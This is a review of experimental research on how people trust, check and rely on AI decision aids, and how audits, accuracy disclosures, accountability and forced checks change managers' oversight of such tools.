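Every system had an accuracy score, on which some bad systems also did well, and a data quality score, which stood for how well the system would cope with new cases. Six groups of participants saw either the accuracy score or no score, in markets where few, a medium number or most of the ten systems were bad. A seventh group saw both scores in a market where most systems were bad. Each participant worked on three tasks over ten rounds. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 47 people.

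Without scores, participants noticed whether bad systems were common but reacted too weakly, using AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. With nine bad systems out of ten, a system picked at random would be right only 22.5% of the time, and people would do far better by themselves. Participants learned only a little over the rounds.

Showing the accuracy score improved people's results when bad systems were few or moderately common. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When most systems were bad, which is when buyers most need help, the benefit shrank, partly because participants became worse at using the scores.

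The scores helped people choose better systems but didn't make them delegate more. A published accuracy figure may therefore be more useful to a manager choosing which forecasting tool to buy than to one deciding whether to use AI at all.

Participants who saw both scores could identify a good system with certainty, and they avoided the bad ones. But they handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the system they chose was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues calculate that this left them around 20% worse off than if they had handed over everything. They suggest risk aversion may be one reason. Overconfidence could be another, since people who think they are right 85% of the time have little to gain from a system that is right 90% of the time. Either way, not knowing how good an AI is explains only part of people's reluctance to use it, so an audit can remove only part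 of that reluctance.

People who saw only the accuracy score in a market with few bad systems did about as well as people who saw both scores in a market with many. Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reports. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the two groups faced different markets. It suggests that removing most of the bad systems helped users about as much as giving them full information about the systems.

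The researchers also assigned the scores themselves. Real suppliers can choose which results to publish, and Erlei and colleagues warn that suppliers have good reason to highlight favourable results and hide the rest. Compulsory disclosure has a mixed record in other markets. Hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to prefer the better-rated ones, while public report cards on healthcare affected which patients providers took on. An AI supplier could similarly look for customers whose sales are easy to forecast.

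### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

People respond to accuracy figures even before they have used a system themselves. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 US adults by the University of Michigan and Michigan State University. Respondents were 32.5% more likely to trust a medical AI if it performed at least as well as a medical professional. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, also raised trust, as did certification by other organisations. As in most of the label experiments, respondents were reacting to a description of the AI.

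The best-known test of how a stated accuracy figure affects trust is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019). They told people how accurate a model had been on data it hadn't seen, then let them watch it make predictions. They measured how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's and how much people said they trusted it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they observed.

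Later findings have been mostly similar. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work in which a model's accuracy and people's previous experience with the model strongly affected how much they relied on it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, conclude from earlier experiments that the accuracy people observe often outweighs the stated figure, although early impressions can persist.

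Their own experiment compared what people learn in an introduction with what they see afterwards. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. Everyone heard in plain terms how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then varied the rest of the introduction:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
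- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer.

Each participant also saw one of five sets of predictions, which differed in how often the AI was right. Participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating how good the predictions were, so they had a reason to pay attention and no reason to exaggerate their trust.

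The set of predictions that people saw explained much more of the variation in their judgements than the introduction did. Among the introductions, only the demonstration of the AI's limitations reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance. This match didn't improve as people rated more predictions.

This result doesn't clearly show that experience matters more than information, because the participants' experience was unusual. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had to judge the AI by its confidence scores and by how convincing its highlighted images looked. This probably explains why they didn't improve. It also makes them fairly similar to managers who rarely learn whether a recommendation was right. After a year with a tool, such managers may feel that they know it well when they have mostly learned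 what its output looks like.

*User Trust Dynamics* (2017) found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an exercise meant to teach people where an AI goes wrong backfired. People who saw its weaknesses early on underestimated its performance and relied on it less, perhaps partly because they overestimated their own ability. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* modelled how people's trust changed as they used AI advice to spot deepfakes, and found that the changes depended on what they had expected. This fits the result for certified systems, where the same poor performance disappointed people more if they had been promised more.

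Expertise may help, but not always. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which endoscopists rationally combined an AI's advice with their own judgement, and another in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust when it was uncertain.

A tool's first few forecasts are limited evidence for overriding its published accuracy figure, because luck can make the tool look worse or better than it is. Suppose our manager buys the tool with the third label, a promise that 90% of forecasts will be close to actual sales. Of her first 15 forecasts, 11 are close, or 73%. A tool that is right 90% of the time would do this badly about once in 18 tries. A tool that is right only 80% of the time has about a one in six chance of making no more than one mistake in its first 15 forecasts.

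A simple way to combine the two sources is to decide how many of her own forecasts the published figure is worth:

estimated accuracy = (*w* × published accuracy + number right so far) ÷ (*w* + number seen so far)

where *w* is the number of her own forecasts that would tell her as much as the published test. If her business is just like those in the test, all 500 forecasts count, *w* is 500, and her estimate barely moves, from 90% to 89.5%. If her customers are so different that she thinks the test is worth only 20 of her own forecasts, the estimate falls to 83%.

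The choice of *w* matters more as the evidence builds up. If 44 of her first 60 forecasts are close, which is still 73%, her estimate is 88% with a *w* of 500 and 77.5% with a *w* of 20. A tool that was right 90% of the time would perform this poorly less than once in a thousand tries, so by then she should doubt that the published test applies to her business at all. She can notice this only if she has recorded all 60 forecasts, because she will remember the 16 bad ones much more easily than the 44 good ones.

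## How a passed audit can weaken the manager's own checking

The purchasing manager can find out how good her forecasting tool is only if she keeps checking its forecasts, and a passed audit may lead her to stop. She might stop for any of three reasons, and stopping is likely to help her company in only one of those cases.

### Three reasons to check less

A manager may check less after a passed audit to save effort. If the audit makes wrong forecasts less likely, an hour of checking will find fewer errors, and she can reasonably spend that hour on something else.

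The manager may also feel that the auditor now shares responsibility for the forecasts. People tend to put less effort into a task in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The manager may leave errors for the auditor to catch, and the auditor may leave the same errors to her because he knows that a manager looks at every forecast.

Finally, she may want a defence. If she orders 80 pallets and sells 40, she can tell her boss that the system had passed an independent audit, which sounds better than saying that 80 looked about right. The audit reduces the blame she faces for a mistake, even if it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

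From the outside, all three look the same: the manager checks less after the audit. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and see whether she goes back to checking:

| What the researchers change | If she was saving effort | If she was sharing responsibility | If she wanted a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the auditor misses most errors | Checks more | Little change | Little change, if the auditor still looks respectable |
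| Her boss makes finding errors in the forecasts her job alone | Little change | Checks more | Little change |
| She knows about the audit but can't mention it to anyone | Little change | Little change | Checks more |

Real managers probably have mixed motives, so the results would be less clear-cut. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with managers who were given an audit report. The evidence comes from studies of recruiters, students and people monitoring simulated machinery, and it covers the first two reasons much better than the third.

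### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a model of a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate. She can act on the signal or investigate, at a cost *C*, to learn for certain whether the candidate is good. If a correct decision is worth 1, she should investigate only when the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. With a *C* of 0.1, she investigates a candidate who is 80% likely to be good but accepts one who is 95% likely to be, even though one in 20 such candidates is bad.

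A more precise AI leaves the recruiter in doubt less often, so she investigates fewer candidates. She makes no mistakes if the AI is useless, because she investigates everyone, or if it is perfect, even though she investigates nobody. With an AI between these extremes, some errors get through, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter never loses from a better AI, because the effort she saves is worth at least as much to her as the accuracy she gives up. Her employer can lose if it cares about accuracy and doesn't share the benefit of her saved effort.

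To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and had to pick candidates who were good at maths. He had built the applications from international skills test data, so he knew how well each candidate had done. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always.

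The instructions told recruiters that the company had reviewed the AI's recommendations against performance data, and gave the share that were correct. This is close to what a manager might read in a validation report, except that the statement came from the company that had hired them and not from an independent validator. Everyone practised first, and the results come from the last 32 applications. The figures for the two AI groups below add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI:

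| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score that counts confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | | 53% | 74% |

The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = .52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on the score that also counts how confident they were, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = .05 or .06, depending on the controls). There is much stronger evidence that they spent longer on each application than recruiters with the better AI, who took about as long as those with no AI. Despite the extra time, recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more of each application.

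Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters who used the better AI should have interfered less, because it would have been right 85% of the time by itself and they were right about 74% of the time. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One was described as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the other as performing "well" and making "some mistakes".

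Dell'Acqua also changed the AI and what people were told about it at the same time, whereas an audit report may change only what a manager believes about the AI she already has. Researchers could isolate that effect by giving everyone the same AI and varying the description, as Collins suggests. The experiment on certified AI for spotting bacterial infestations came closer to this design, and the certificate lowered vigilance only slightly.

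### Checking after somebody else

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects, in four blocks of 80. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects it had found. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks but missed 5 of 24 in the fourth.

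Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed about twice as many. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot still moved the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. A manager could similarly scroll through every forecast before approving it but pay little attention to what it contains.

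The result doesn't show that shared responsibility was the cause. The effort-saving explanation also fits, because after the robot had found 72 defects without a miss, the students had good reason to think that a careful search would find nothing more. The students were still useful, since the robot and the average student together found 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block. Students working alone would have found about 20 if they found other defects as often as they found the five that the robot missed.

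*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier research on people who share a checking task. In two aviation studies, two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected that crew members had cut back on cross-checking, but didn't measure it. Studies in a simulated chemical plant did measure checking, and found that people checked an automated system less when they had a partner. In one, two partners together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person working alone.

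Other studies in the review looked at people who check the same work one after the other, as a manager does after an auditor. When a very reliable person had already checked a document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first person was less reliable. In another study, people searching for flaws in a metal component found just as many whether or not they had been told that their colleague was highly experienced. This was probably because both groups could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

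Cymek's two experiments used simulated mammograms, and each had about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group slacked off, and people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first inspectors. An earlier experiment on chemical quality control had similar results.

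These results suggest that people respond more to evidence that the first checker is good than to sharing the job. In the experiments where people couldn't see the first checker's results, they shared responsibility just as much but didn't reduce their effort. The main counterexample is the simulated chemical plant study. The comparison also isn't a clean test, because visible marks change the task by showing people where to look.

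These experiments differ from the situation of a manager with an audit report. The inspectors mostly looked for small flaws in images that the first checker had also examined, whereas an auditor has usually examined the system but not this week's forecast. The manager also can't watch the auditor get 72 items right in a row, so her trust in the audit depends on its reputation. The closest evidence on actual managers is the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which some managers found fewer errors and took less responsibility for the document when they thought an "AI employee" had written it.

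### The audit as an excuse

There is much less evidence that managers use audits to protect themselves. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites a study by Alnuaimi and colleagues of 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, which found that diffused responsibility and the attribution of blame both helped explain how a team's size and dispersion affected loafing. But the participants shared a task with teammates, and the study didn't involve an audit.

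An experiment on corporate sustainability reports offers an indirect hint, though it did not involve AI. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) asked people how much business risk, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation, auditors faced from an assurance job. On a scale of 1 to 11, business students rated the risk 6.9 for reasonable assurance and 5.8 for limited assurance, while experienced auditors rated it 6.6 and 5.4. Both groups therefore saw more risk for auditors in reasonable assurance, the higher level. The researchers did not ask whether the higher level also left the company's managers with less to lose.

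If managers do use audits this way, a manager would prefer a famous auditor to a better one her boss has never heard of. She might follow an audited forecast that she privately thinks is wrong, because she would be blamed less for an error if the audited system had made it too. She might also avoid looking closely, since once she has found a problem she can't claim she had no reason to doubt the forecast. The excuse works only if her boss asks whether the system passed its audit but not how she checked the forecast.

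### Misreading what the audit covered

A manager with none of these motives may still check too little because she misunderstands what the audit covered. If the auditors tested only forecasts for established products but she remembers that they "checked the forecasts", she may stop checking forecasts for new products too.

The best evidence on such misreadings comes from experiments on corporate reports. None involved AI, but the levels of assurance are the same ones an auditor of an AI system might use.

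Bhaskar and colleagues gave 110 experienced auditors and 117 business students a fictitious electronics company's report on its water use. Some read that the report had received reasonable assurance and others that it had received limited assurance, and the wording explained that limited assurance involves much less work. Everyone had to answer questions about this correctly before continuing. They then rated their confidence in the report from 1 to 11:

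| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Business students | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but they lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The auditors are a sensible benchmark because they know what the work involves, though they could be too cautious. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is also fairly weak (p = .042 one-tailed, which would be about .08 two-tailed).

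Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, ran a similar experiment with financial analysts in Turkey, who read a fictitious construction company's report on how it fights bribery. These are the averages on a scale of 1 to 7, combining the two types of audit firm that the researchers compared:

| | No assurance | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
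|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the report | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Likelihood of recommending the shares | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Likelihood of buying the shares themselves | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Quick and Yalçin conclude that analysts understand levels of assurance and react to them. The analysts rated reasonable assurance as the higher level and trusted the report more when it had that level. But they were almost as willing to recommend the shares under limited assurance as under reasonable assurance, and just as willing to buy them. We can't call this a mistake, because nobody knows how much the level should have mattered.

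The researchers left out analysts who failed checks on what they had read. This is normal in an experiment, but a company can't leave out managers who misremember an audit, so the excluded analysts may be more informative than the rest. Of the 237 analysts who answered, 84 couldn't correctly say whether the bribery report had received any assurance, and another 37 got the provider's name wrong. In the group whose report had no assurance, only 23 of 52 passed the checks. All of them had read that a large firm audited the company's accounts and had always approved them, so some may have assumed that the audit also covered the bribery report.

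Skipping checks after an audit can be sensible, but it can lead to a loss if the manager misreads what the audit covered. If the credit manager stopped checking because of an audit that covered only how the supplier stores data, he would lose an average of $50,000 on each recommendation he followed, the same as with no check at all.

### When checking less is the right response

Managers can still be right to check less after a good audit, as in the credit example, if the audit is as reliable as they believe. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have made better decisions by following the stronger AI every time. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, the second inspectors searched for less time than the first but detected about as many targets, with fewer false alarms. The pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

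The manager can also use the time she saves to check riskier forecasts. Suppose she reviews 40 forecasts a week. Thirty are for established products, which the audit covered, and 2% of these have serious errors. Ten are for new or promoted products, which it didn't cover, and 20% of these have serious errors. She catches 30% of serious errors if she spends three minutes on a forecast and 60% if she spends twelve. (These figures are invented.)

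| What she does | Minutes a week | Serious errors she acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 3 minutes on every forecast | 120 | 1.8 |
| Skips established products and spends 12 minutes on each of the others | 120 | 1.4 |
| Skips established products and spends 3 minutes on each of the others | 30 | 2.0 |
| Thinks the audit covered everything and stops checking | 0 | 2.6 |

If she still spends two hours, she can act on fewer errors than before. The third option may also be worthwhile, since it saves an hour and a half a week and lets through only about one more serious error every five or six weeks.

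People don't necessarily move their attention to where it is most useful, though. In the chemical quality-control experiment that Cymek reviews, the second checkers also had another task for which they alone were responsible. They checked less but put no more effort into the other task. A company that wants the second option in the table should probably tell its managers which forecasts to spend the extra time on.

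### What a company would need to measure

The share of planted errors that managers catch, before and after they hear about the audit, is a better measure of their checking than the time they spend on each output. The students who followed the robot took their time and still missed more defects. Somebody should remove any planted errors that managers miss before the company acts on the outputs. The company should plant errors both in outputs that the audit covered and in outputs that it didn't, because a fall in the share caught in the second group would suggest that managers have misread the audit's scope.

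If possible, the company should tell some randomly chosen teams about the audit a few months before the others. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a busy season for an effect of the audit. It would also need about 170 planted errors in each group to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of forecasts a week, but not for one that makes a few large loans.

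The company needs to know how many real errors managers act on, what those errors cost, and how much time they spend checking. It gains if the combined cost of errors and checking falls by more than the price of the audit. It should also ask managers what they think the auditor examined. If they are wrong, it can correct them in a sentence and see whether they start checking again.

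## How the prospect of being audited changes the manager's checking

A company can audit its managers' use of AI as well as the AI itself. For example, the purchasing manager might know that someone from head office will pick some of her orders each quarter and ask why she followed the forecast. Psychologists call this accountability, meaning that a person expects to have to justify a decision to someone who may judge her for it.

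Expecting an audit could make the manager check the forecast more carefully. If she expects a question about the promotions calendar, she will probably open it. But she could also prepare by choosing the order that is easiest to defend, which may mean following the forecast even in a week when her own feeling about the weather is right.

A review by Lerner and Tetlock, summarised in Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know what their audience thought. Companies rarely meet the second condition. For example, a manager whose boss championed the forecasting tool knows which answer the boss would like.

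*The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 participants rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for accurate ones. Half also heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's view gave harsher and less accurate ratings than the rest, although some of them stood to gain from being accurate.

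What people find easy to defend may also depend on their job. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability led account and research staff to give research more weight in their predictions, but it affected creative staff differently.

### What people have to answer for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their 1999 flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one part of it. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who were accountable for speed or for tracking a moving target did not improve. A company that mainly asks managers to explain slow approvals therefore shouldn't expect them to check more.

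*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable during simulated flights and found no significant difference in their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

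Managers may resemble the pilots more than the students. They already answer to somebody for their decisions, so one more review may add little, whereas a student in a laboratory starts with almost no accountability. Wilkins also points out that most of the experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

A manager can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process she used to make it. Outcomes are easier to audit, since a loan default or an empty shelf is hard to dispute, but they also depend on luck.

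In the credit example with the weaker analyst, who catches only half of the wrong recommendations, one manager does no check of his own and gives credit to 20 chains that she has passed. A second manager gives credit to 20 such chains only after his own check, which catches 60% of the remaining errors. The first has a 17% chance of seeing no defaults, while the second has a 52% chance of seeing at least one. The first will have no more defaults than the second about 38% of the time, so a boss who counts defaults will often be unable to tell which manager checked.

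The boss may also misjudge how much the manager contributed to an outcome. According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), outside observers such as managers may blame the users of a highly capable system for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust it. Users who expect this have a reason to overrule the system too often.

Reviewing how a manager made a decision, rather than how it turned out, avoids punishing her for bad luck. A reviewer can ask what evidence she looked at, what would have changed her mind and whether she had information the tool lacked. But she may learn to produce good paperwork instead of checking carefully. A chatbot can write a plausible justification for an order in seconds, so the reviewer should prefer evidence that is harder to make up afterwards, such as a record of which files she opened before approving the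 order.

In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks whether scrutinising the process tends to produce more accurate judgements than scrutinising only the outcome. A trial under way since October 2025, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, may help to answer a related question for managers who use AI. Participants forecast demand for a product, and the researchers vary whether participants are accountable for the AI's errors. The trial has no results yet.

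### Operating and reporting decisions

Managers use the same estimate for different purposes. A company might value a warehouse to decide whether to sell it (an operating decision) or to state its value in the accounts (a reporting decision). Outsiders are more likely to question a reported figure.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested whether people use advice differently when an estimate is for their own decision than when they report it to someone else. They asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report it on a business loan application. Participants then received a valuation from an estate agent called Val Jones or an algorithm called eValEstate, and gave a final estimate. Half were told that 90% of the adviser's valuations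 came within $5,000 of the sale price. The experiment covered all eight combinations of purpose, adviser and whether participants were told the accuracy rate.

| Average weight of advice | No accuracy rate | Told 90% were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, deciding whether to sell | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
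| Estate agent, reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 |

(The two approximate figures are worked out from the averages for both advisers, assuming groups of equal size.)

The accuracy rate made people rely more on the estate agent, both when they were deciding whether to sell and when they were reporting. It made them rely more on the algorithm only when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that are inaccurate, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Another possible explanation is that reliance on the algorithm was already high in the reporting group and had little room to rise. They consider this less likely, because the accuracy rate made the estate agent seem more credible to people who were reporting, but not the algorithm.

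The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The test of whether all three factors interacted gave a one-tailed p-value of .02, and the two-tailed value is just under .05. Among people advised by the algorithm, the test of whether the accuracy rate's effect differed between the two purposes has a two-tailed p-value of about .12.

The evidence for the difference in the first column is stronger. Without an accuracy rate, people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.72 when reporting and 0.53 when deciding whether to sell (p < .01). But reporting raised their concern about justifying the advice only from 3.4 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. A real audit would presumably create more pressure than an imaginary loan application.

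The experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so someone who valued the house at $300,000 was told $282,000, and someone who valued it at $400,000 was told $376,000. Those two pieces of advice can't both be within $5,000 of the house's sale price.

A follow-up with 101 people suggests why pressure to justify a figure could favour the algorithm. Participants had to report the house's value and could choose either adviser. Of those told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate, although the difference was only borderline significant. On average, participants thought people were more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error. So some may have chosen the algorithm because it looked impartial, even if they expected it to make more mistakes.

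A purchasing manager who has to send her forecast to the company's bank might do the same, but it is less clear whether that would protect her from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments about judges who used an algorithm and found no support for the blame effects they expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm.

### Managers who don't ask the AI

Audits can also miss managers relying too little on AI. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes research sponsored by CIMA, a professional body for management accountants. Participants played a manager who had five minutes to choose between three machines or three job candidates using five objective criteria. They could pay to see an algorithm's recommendation.

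About 50% of people asked for the algorithm's recommendation when buying a machine, but only about 20% did when hiring. Explaining the algorithm's general benefits brought the two figures close together, mainly because more people asked for advice on hiring. A technical explanation of how it worked helped less. Almost 80% of those who asked took the recommendation into account, so most of the reluctance came before people saw it.

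Some participants may have been right not to ask for advice, since it cost money and FM magazine doesn't report how much better people did with it. The research also didn't vary how accountable participants were for their decisions. But it shows a gap in any audit that examines only the AI outputs managers accepted. If managers are questioned only after following a bad recommendation, they can avoid questions by not using the tool. An auditor should therefore also examine recommendations that managers rejected and decisions they made without requesting one.

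### Recording one's own estimate first

A simple rule would require the manager to enter her own number before she sees the AI's. In the purchasing example, the system would record her 60, show her the tool's 80, and then record her order of 70. After the week ended, it would add the 74 pallets that sold.

After a year, a reviewer could compare the average errors of the manager's first estimates, the tool's forecasts and her final orders. If her orders are usually less accurate than the forecasts, she should adjust the forecasts less. If her orders are more accurate, she probably knows something that the forecasts don't reflect.

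The evidence that asking for a first estimate helps measure reliance is much better than the evidence that it improves reliance. Everyone in the house experiment gave an estimate first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so changed their reliance. People still moved a long way from their first estimates, with the groups' average weights between 0.53 and 0.79.

Making a serious estimate takes time. A manager with 40 forecasts to review on a Monday morning will probably type in last week's sales as her "own" estimate for most of them. A company could reduce the work by requiring first estimates only for large orders and a random selection of small ones. Some managers are also likely to defend their first number out of pride, which would make underreliance worse.

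### Sceptical instructions and forced checks

Telling managers to be sceptical is easy, but it can backfire. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes four experiments, with 131 participants in total, in which people sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did the task first alone and then, at least a day later in the laboratory experiments, with advice they thought came from an AI. The researchers wrote the advice and made it worse for part of the session.

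Half of the participants received a neutral instruction, while the others were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The sceptical group did worse, although the researchers had expected it to do better. The instruction made no difference to how much people said they trusted or distrusted the AI. After the advice got worse, both groups reported more trust and less distrust, again contrary to the researchers' expectations.

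A manager who becomes more sceptical of a tool in general benefits only if she can spot its bad outputs. If the tool is right 85% of the time and she rejects ten more of its outputs at random, she will throw away eight or nine good ones to avoid one or two bad ones.

More specific warnings may work better. In *Check the box!*, people used an AI system to preselect job applicants. Those who heard about the errors the system could make checked more thoroughly, but those who were told they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, though the better selectors may have been more careful to begin with.

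Training has had mixed results. Skitka found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A manager may therefore learn to question a strange forecast but not to notice when the tool has failed to forecast a promotion. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

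A forced check goes further than an instruction, because the manager can't accept an output until she has completed a particular step. For the 80 pallets, the procedure might be:

1. The tool lists the two or three facts that most affected its forecast.
2. The manager opens the source for one of them, such as the promotions calendar.
3. She enters what the source says, without seeing the tool's version.
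4. If the two versions differ, the system blocks the order until she has resolved the difference.

Having the manager type in the promotion's start date is better than having her tick a box marked "I have checked this forecast", because she can't enter the date without looking. But this can only catch mistakes in the facts the tool lists, so it won't reveal a customer's closure that the tool has missed.

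*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a system without looking at evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, where they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Forcing the manager to open the calendar should help with weak bias. But strong bias would remain if she saw that the promotion had been cancelled and assumed that the tool must have allowed for it, which is why the fourth step blocks the order.

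A required check can also become routine, as it seems to have for the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot. Checking 40 forecasts a week at five minutes each would take more than three hours, so the company should require checks only for orders where a mistake would be expensive.

### Random re-examination

A company can also let managers accept outputs as usual and re-examine some of them later. To do this properly, it would need to:

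1. keep a record of every AI output and what the manager did with it
2. choose a sample at random after the decisions, so that managers can't predict which ones will be in it
3. have someone else redo the check, using only the information available at the time and without knowing how the decision turned out
4. count the errors and ask the managers about them.

Suppose that managers accepted 2,000 AI outputs last year. A reviewer re-examines 100 of them and finds four with serious errors. The obvious estimate is that 4% of all accepted outputs had serious errors, or 80 of them, but the sample is small. These are the 95% confidence intervals, meaning ranges calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time:

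| Outputs re-examined | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.1–9.9% |
| 400 | 16 | 4% | 2.3–6.4% |

If the reviewer finds four errors in 100 outputs, the total for the year could therefore be anywhere from 22 to almost 200. If the reviewer finds none, there could still be about 70. The width of the range depends mainly on how many outputs the reviewer examines and hardly at all on what share of the year's outputs they make up, so a sample of 100 would give nearly the same range of error rates if managers had accepted 20,000 outputs.

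These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 70% and raises no false alarms, the estimate rises from 4% to 5.7%, and the range becomes 1.6–14.2%. At half an hour per output, she would need 50 hours to examine 100 outputs and 200 hours to examine 400.

Random re-examination might also make managers check more, because any output could be the one they have to explain. Suppose a manager accepts 20 wrong outputs in a year. If the company re-examines a random 5% of outputs, there is a 64% chance that the sample will include at least one of the 20, and about a 51% chance that a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will find at least one. Those chances seem high enough to matter to most people. But the experiments described above didn't test random re-examination, so this effect on managers' checking is a guess.

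The main weakness is that a sample large enough to estimate the company's error rate is usually too small to estimate any one manager's. If the 100 sampled outputs come equally from 20 managers, each manager has five. A manager with one error in five might be careless or just unlucky, so the company should ask her about that decision rather than treat 20% as her error rate. A simple random sample also gives a $500 order the same chance of selection as a $900,000 loan. The company can sample large decisions more heavily, as long as it adjusts for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

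### Planted errors

Random re-examination depends on finding real errors, which may be rare, but the company can decide how many errors to plant.

The flight experiment in which students missed events when their aid was silent also shows that planted errors can reveal how often people follow wrong advice. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six, contradicting instruments that the students knew to be accurate. On average, students followed 3.9 of the six wrong directions, and 23% followed all six. Only one student followed none.

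A company that looked only at overall results would have missed this, because students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid helped, but the students using it could have done even better by checking the instruments when it was wrong.

A similar experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students a prescribing system that was sometimes wrong. They accepted its false alerts 52–66% of the time, depending on how complicated the case was and whether the researchers interrupted them. They were also more likely to miss real prescribing errors when the system was wrong than when they had no system.

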